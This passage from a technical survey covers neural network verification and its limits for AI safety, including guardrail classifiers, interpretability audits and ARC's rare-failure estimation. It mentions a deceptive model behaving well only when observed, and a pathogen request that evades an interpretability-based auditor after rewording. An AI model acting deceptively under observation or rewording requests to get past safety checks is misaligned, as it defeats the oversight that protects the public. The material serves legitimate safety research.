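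A sampled range can never be wider than the true one, so the method adds a margin at each end. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the gaps between the largest few samples to estimate how far the true maximum is above the largest one. If each end of each range is wrong with probability at most p, all the ranges in a network of m neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

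Marzari and colleagues added this step to α,β-CROWN and aimed for at least 99% confidence on four benchmarks from earlier competitions.

| Benchmark | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled with sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 45 in 26 s | 45 in 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 32 in 90 s | 32 in 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting | 72 | 70 in 1,554 s | 72 in 409 s |
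| TinyImageNet | 24 | 18 in 1,430 s | 24 in 426 s |

All eight additional verdicts were "robust". No proof confirms them, since the sound version of the tool had failed on those instances.

The 99% guarantee depends on an assumption about how a neuron's values are distributed near their maximum, and the formula for the margin is an approximation. In the paper's worked example, the margin is too small for one inner neuron, whose widened range ends at 19.92 although the neuron reaches 20 at the input (2, 3). The final bound was still valid because CROWN doesn't need the upper end of the range for a neuron that is always active. A narrow spike that the samples miss would be more dangerous, since it wouldn't affect the gaps between them.

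Raising the confidence also loosens the bounds substantially here, unlike in the counting test. On a digit classifier, the bounds became looser than α-CROWN's sound ones once the confidence exceeded 99.5%. The method is therefore useful for deciding which unsolved properties to search longer, but its verdicts should be listed separately from proofs.

### Certificates for controllers under random disturbances

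For a controller in a noisy environment, the requirement itself may be a probability, such as a 95% chance of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a second network, V, as a certificate for this. V must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least B throughout the unsafe region.
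- Outside the goal and the unsafe region, V decreases on average as the system moves.

The chance of reaching the goal safely is then at least 1 − 1/B. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and tends to fall reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so B = 20 is enough to guarantee a 95% chance.

Kong and colleagues compare two ways to enforce the conditions. One method divides the state space into cells and trains V until interval bounds prove the conditions in every cell. This took about seven minutes for a pendulum with a learned controller and 32 hours for the five-dimensional version of a simple random process.

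The other method is scenario optimization. It fixes every layer of V except the last, which makes the conditions linear in the remaining weights. It then solves a linear program over a million sampled states, which took 94 seconds for the ten-dimensional process. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold on all but 0.013% of the state space, measured by the sampling distribution.

The calculated chance of success in ten dimensions was 99.9994%, but this figure relies on the argument from V, which requires the four conditions to hold everywhere. The sampling method permits a small region where they don't. If the system passes through that region, V may rise and the bound on the risk no longer follows. Lin and Bansal's test avoids this problem because it samples starting states and simulates each run to the end, so its guarantee applies directly to the outcomes. However, it covers only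 random starting states, and their simulations included no random disturbances.

Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with their certificates, but only with the cell-based method. The largest of these systems had three dimensions. One of them, a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours.

### What the user gains and what can defeat the promise

With sampling, users can test a network without seeing inside it, as long as the supplier lets them run it. Sampling also tests the deployed program itself, including rounding errors, preprocessing and any operation that a verifier doesn't support. Softmax, layer normalization and unstable neurons don't cause the difficulties for sampling that they cause for verifiers.

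An adversary who can choose the input can defeat an average-case guarantee. In the altered running example, the adversary would choose the corner and cause a violation every time. The guarantee from randomized smoothing does hold against an adversary, but only for changes within the certified radius.

The guarantee weakens as the input distribution shifts away from the one used in testing. If no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely as it was during testing, the violation probability is at most c·δ. For c = 10, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%. If the system receives inputs in operation that the test distribution never produces, c is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the violation probability.

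Even without distribution shift, the violations can all be concentrated in one kind of case. If 1% of flights take place in fog, a network can be wrong on every one of them and still have 99% coverage. The remedy is to test foggy flights separately, with a full set of foggy samples.

A small probability of failure also leads to regular failures when a system is used often. A controller that makes ten decisions a second, each with a 0.1% chance of a violation, will average one violation every 100 seconds. Sampling whole flights or trips is therefore better than sampling single decisions, because δ is then the probability of a failure per trip. Each sample takes longer to simulate, however, and while 13,809 simulated trips may be feasible, 13.8 billion are not.

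## Large language models and worst-case claims in AI safety

Many AI safety researchers want worst-case guarantees because even very rare failures can be catastrophic. If a language model answers a billion requests a day and one answer in a billion is catastrophic, such as working instructions for a weapon, it gives about one such answer a day. This failure rate hardly changes any average score, and random tests would need billions of samples to rule it out. A powerful system might also do irreversible damage the first time it fails, before anyone can retrain it.

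AI safety researchers who seek worst-case guarantees want to rule out models using their abilities for harmful ends, which is a narrower goal than ruling out all errors. Misremembering a date, for example, is a failure but a harmless one. Proving that a model obeys a rule against harmful behavior might be easier than proving it correct, because a well-trained model could satisfy the rule by a wide margin.

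Researchers have three main techniques for finding or ruling out inputs that make a model behave catastrophically. In adversarial training, people or other models search for such inputs, and developers train the model on whatever they find. The search can always miss something. For example, if finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. Interpretability researchers study the model's internals. Training develops only the abilities that a model uses during training, so the parts of the network behind a dangerous ability should be active on ordinary data, where researchers might find them. But researchers can't guarantee that their tools will reveal all of those parts. Verification would prove that no catastrophic input exists. It is difficult for language models because of the networks' size and structure and, above all, because there is no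 specification to verify them against.

### Size, attention and text

Verifiers already struggle with vision transformers of 76,000 parameters, and current language models have billions.

The first obstacle to verifying a large language model is memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all weights and bounding coefficients on one GPU. A model with 8 billion 32-bit parameters takes up 32 GB before the verifier stores any bounds, and most teams in the competition had a GPU with 24 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt techniques that developers use to train large models across several GPUs. But more memory doesn't tighten the loose bounds on attention layers.

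Text poses a difficulty that images don't, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers can perturb the embedding, the vector that the model assigns to each token, but a small box around an embedding consists almost entirely of points that no text produces, and it may not reach even the nearest synonym. A box also can't represent inserting or deleting a word, which shifts everything after it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) handles such edits by rewriting the transformer as a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time. The paper shows this equivalence for a single layer.

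*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify a whole language model, though an old one, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The version tested has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method combines the network's derivatives with zonotopes to certify that the model's top choice for the next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly.

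Its bounds depend on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With 2.0, no errors appeared in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, but the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. These certificates are better read as strong empirical evidence, because choosing a multiplier at which errors stop appearing in tests doesn't make a verifier sound in the sense used so far.

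Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, are developing ZonoGPT, a family of enclosing sets for large GPT models.

### Nobody has a formula for harm

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. ACAS Xu's designers could write "do not report that all is clear" as an inequality between the network's five output scores. No such inequality separates harmful text from harmless text, and the same sentence may be harmful in one conversation and useful in another.

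One proposal is to use a slower, trusted model as the specification and prove that the fast model never gives an answer the slow one would reject. Somebody would still have to build the slow model and justify using it as the specification. The proof may also take a lot of computation, because a branch-and-bound search can involve millions of subproblems, and in each one the verifier would have to bound the judgments of a large network, not just query it at a few points.

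The usual way out is to define harm by examples. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, does this for two filters that could screen a chatbot's inputs. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. Ladner and colleagues describe how its creators produce a specification:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the filter must recognize.
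2. Generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Use another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a vector. The filter receives 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors, and require the filter to give the right answer everywhere in it.

Each filter has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and only about 4,200 parameters, which explains why α,β-CROWN could settle every instance. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger. A new paraphrase is guaranteed the right answer only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, which no one has proved it will do.

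### Guardrail classifiers

Companies that deploy language models often add a guardrail classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to three guardrail classifiers they had built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded the vectors entering its last layer, and enclosed them in a box rotated to fit them closely. The proof covers only the last layer, which is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, so verification is trivial even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

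All the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through, which Kezins and colleagues call safety holes. Splitting the vectors into clusters with a box each didn't help. But the classifier had scored some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A box around all 10,000 vectors contains those of the misclassified texts, so the verifier could not have returned a proof. Running the classifier on the texts would have found the same failures along with the actual words, whereas the verifier's counterexamples are vectors that nobody can turn back into text.

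Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The table compares this share with the classifier's results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test texts. The lower threshold is the one at which the classifier catches every toxic test text.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught | Calculated share | Share at lower threshold | Harmless texts blocked at lower threshold |
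|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 | 55% | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90% | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 80% | 80% | 3 |

The Llama classifier caught every toxic text but has a calculated share of only 80%, while GPT-2 missed 15 and has a share of 90%. This mismatch suggests that the calculated shares depend heavily on how well a bell curve fits the vectors. For Llama, the researchers also had to ignore correlations between the vector's entries, since 10,000 texts are too few to estimate them. BERT reaches 100%, but with a threshold that blocks more than half of all harmless texts.

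Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only harms that resemble the examples. A proof based on a set of toxic remarks, for instance, would not cover requests for weapons or private data.

### Verifying an interpretation

If harm is hard to define, verification might still make other safety methods more reliable. Interpretability researchers often can't interpret a language model's neurons because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things, so they train a replacement network that imitates one part of the model using only a few of its own neurons, called features, at a time. Each feature gets a label, such as "pathogens", that a safety auditor can read, but this works only if the replacement behaves like the original.

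Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable the labels are. In their example, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the request passes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after such changes in five families of models. For one kind of replacement network on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20.

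When new wording changes the features, the cause may be the model itself rather than the replacement network. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to bound the difference between the two. They gave the original part and its replacement the same input, subtracted one output from the other and searched for the smallest limit that the verifier could prove. In GPT-2's first layer, the typical proved limit was below 1 for every entry of the vector. This guarantee is weak, because paraphrases change the model's own values by similar amounts. In later layers the limits were larger, but attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds are not the only cause of the increase.

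Certified training helped here too, reducing the proved limit by about 90% for a replacement network in GPT-2's sixth layer and leaving fewer features active. Even so, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features after a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

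These proofs start in the middle of the model. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff ran paraphrases through GPT-2, recorded the values that reached the layer and enclosed them in a convex set. Another paraphrase could produce values outside that set. To cover such cases, they propose verifying one block at a time and checking that every possible output of a block lies inside the next block's input set. The sets are still too small for that, by a factor of about five in the sixth layer. Enlarging them would loosen the limits again, so it is unclear whether the proofs for separate blocks can be linked without retraining the language model.

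### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten proofs about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest, aiming to prove a lower bound on their accuracy. The transformers have one attention layer, and softmax is their only nonlinearity.

With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, a proof by brute force runs the network on all 64^4, or about 17 million, inputs. With K = 10 there are more than 10^18. Now suppose somebody has worked out that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can follow this explanation:

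1. For each pair of numbers, calculate from the weights how much more attention the larger one gets.
2. For each number, calculate how far attending to it raises its own score above the others.
3. Count an input as correct only if the advantage in the second step outweighs the most that the smaller numbers could contribute.

There are only 64² = 4,096 pairs, so this takes thousands of calculations instead of the millions that brute force takes. The result is only a lower bound on accuracy, because some inputs that the network gets right will fail the test in the third step.

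*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a bound on performance. A bad explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, but the bound is still valid, so researchers can use the bound and the proof length to grade explanations. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds.

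The main obstacle was what the paper calls compounding structureless errors. No explanation matches the weights exactly, and the leftover differences look like noise. A proof has to assume that these errors add up in the worst possible way. A hundred random errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1, and later steps magnify the excess. This happened even in one-layer networks trained on a very simple task. The paper suggests estimating the errors' typical effect instead of bounding the worst case.

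### Estimating rare failures without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is building its research program on estimates of that kind. It wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate would be useful even if no test had ever produced a catastrophe.

The altered running example shows why the weights can be more informative than samples. Its extra term, 1000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.998), pushes y above the limit of 2.5 only in one corner, where x1 + x2 exceeds about 1.9985. This region is a triangle with two sides of 0.0015, and it covers about three ten-millionths of the square. A random test will probably miss it, but anyone who reads the formula can see that the extra term rises steeply near (1, 1).

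Nobody can do this by hand for a large network, so ARC uses approximations. One of its main results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer network for normally distributed inputs by tracking the mean, variance and further statistics of the neurons from layer to layer. A crude version treats x1 + x2 in the original running example as a normal variable. If x1 and x2 are uniform and independent, their sum has mean 0 and variance 2/3, which gives an estimated average of √(2/3)/√(2π) ≈ 0.326 after the ReLU. The second neuron has the same average, so the estimate for y is 0.65, compared with a true average of 0.667.

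According to ARC, the full algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation than random sampling, averaged over networks with random weights. ARC conjectures that such a method exists for every architecture, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC's estimators must not rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, since a deceptive model could behave well only when observed.

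The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate than averages. The same normal approximation puts the chance that x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9985 at 0.7%, about 25,000 times too high. These estimates are not bounds, so they can also be too low, which would be worse.

Trained networks are even harder than random ones, because training creates structure that the default assumptions do not account for. ARC wants to detect this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. It expects that it will have to monitor training, since cryptographers believe that some finished programs work in ways that no efficient observer can discover. This is still only a plan, and one of ARC's researchers admits that the group does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure and using it. The same researcher calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected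 part of the agenda, so the missing specification is a problem here too.

### Proofs about the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, a plan to extend proofs from a model's outputs to their consequences. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system's actions keep the modeled world within the specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research toward it. Closed-loop verification of aircraft and power grids already has this form on a small scale.

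Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such guarantees. Small cases partly support this objection. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, which involves only two aircraft and ten seconds, whether the system counted as safe depended on one assumption about how hard a pilot pulls on the controls. A chatbot affects the world through the people who read its answers, and no equation describes how they will act.

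The world model doesn't have to be exact, but it does have to allow for everything that could really happen, just as a relaxation encloses everything a network can output. Engineers treat wind and sensor noise this way. But if the model allows for too much, true properties become unprovable, and the claim that reality stays within the model still has to be justified empirically. The plan therefore looks most promising where the physics is well understood and the system can act only through a few channels, such as generator settings, and it offers much less for a general assistant.

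### Proofs about code that language models write

Researchers have had far more success using language models to prove properties of software than proving properties of the models themselves. A file compression program has an obvious specification, which is that decompressing the result must return the original. Its code also consists of steps that somebody chose for a reason, and a proof can follow them. Learned weights have no obvious specification, and they don't consist of deliberately chosen steps that a proof could follow.

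Much of this work uses Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Lean (2026) describes how Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, after rewriting it in the programming language Rust. A tool translates the engineers' ordinary Rust code into Lean, and the proofs adapt as the code changes. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, combine this kind of translation with libraries of cryptographic specifications and use two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, to write the proofs. Anthropic's October 2026 proofs about the compiled code of 123 software libraries also concern programs with stated properties.

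AI systems now write specifications too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude Code produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) had AI agents study three real codebases, decide what to prove and prove it, with almost no human work. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

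This is a worst-case guarantee that a user can get from a language model today. The user doesn't have to trust the model, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whether the fault is a mistake or an attempt to deceive. The user does have to read the theorem, because a proof of something true but irrelevant will also pass the check. Few people will read all 1,200 theorems.

The guarantee also covers only the verified code. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, using large numbers of generated inputs. The attack exposed a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.
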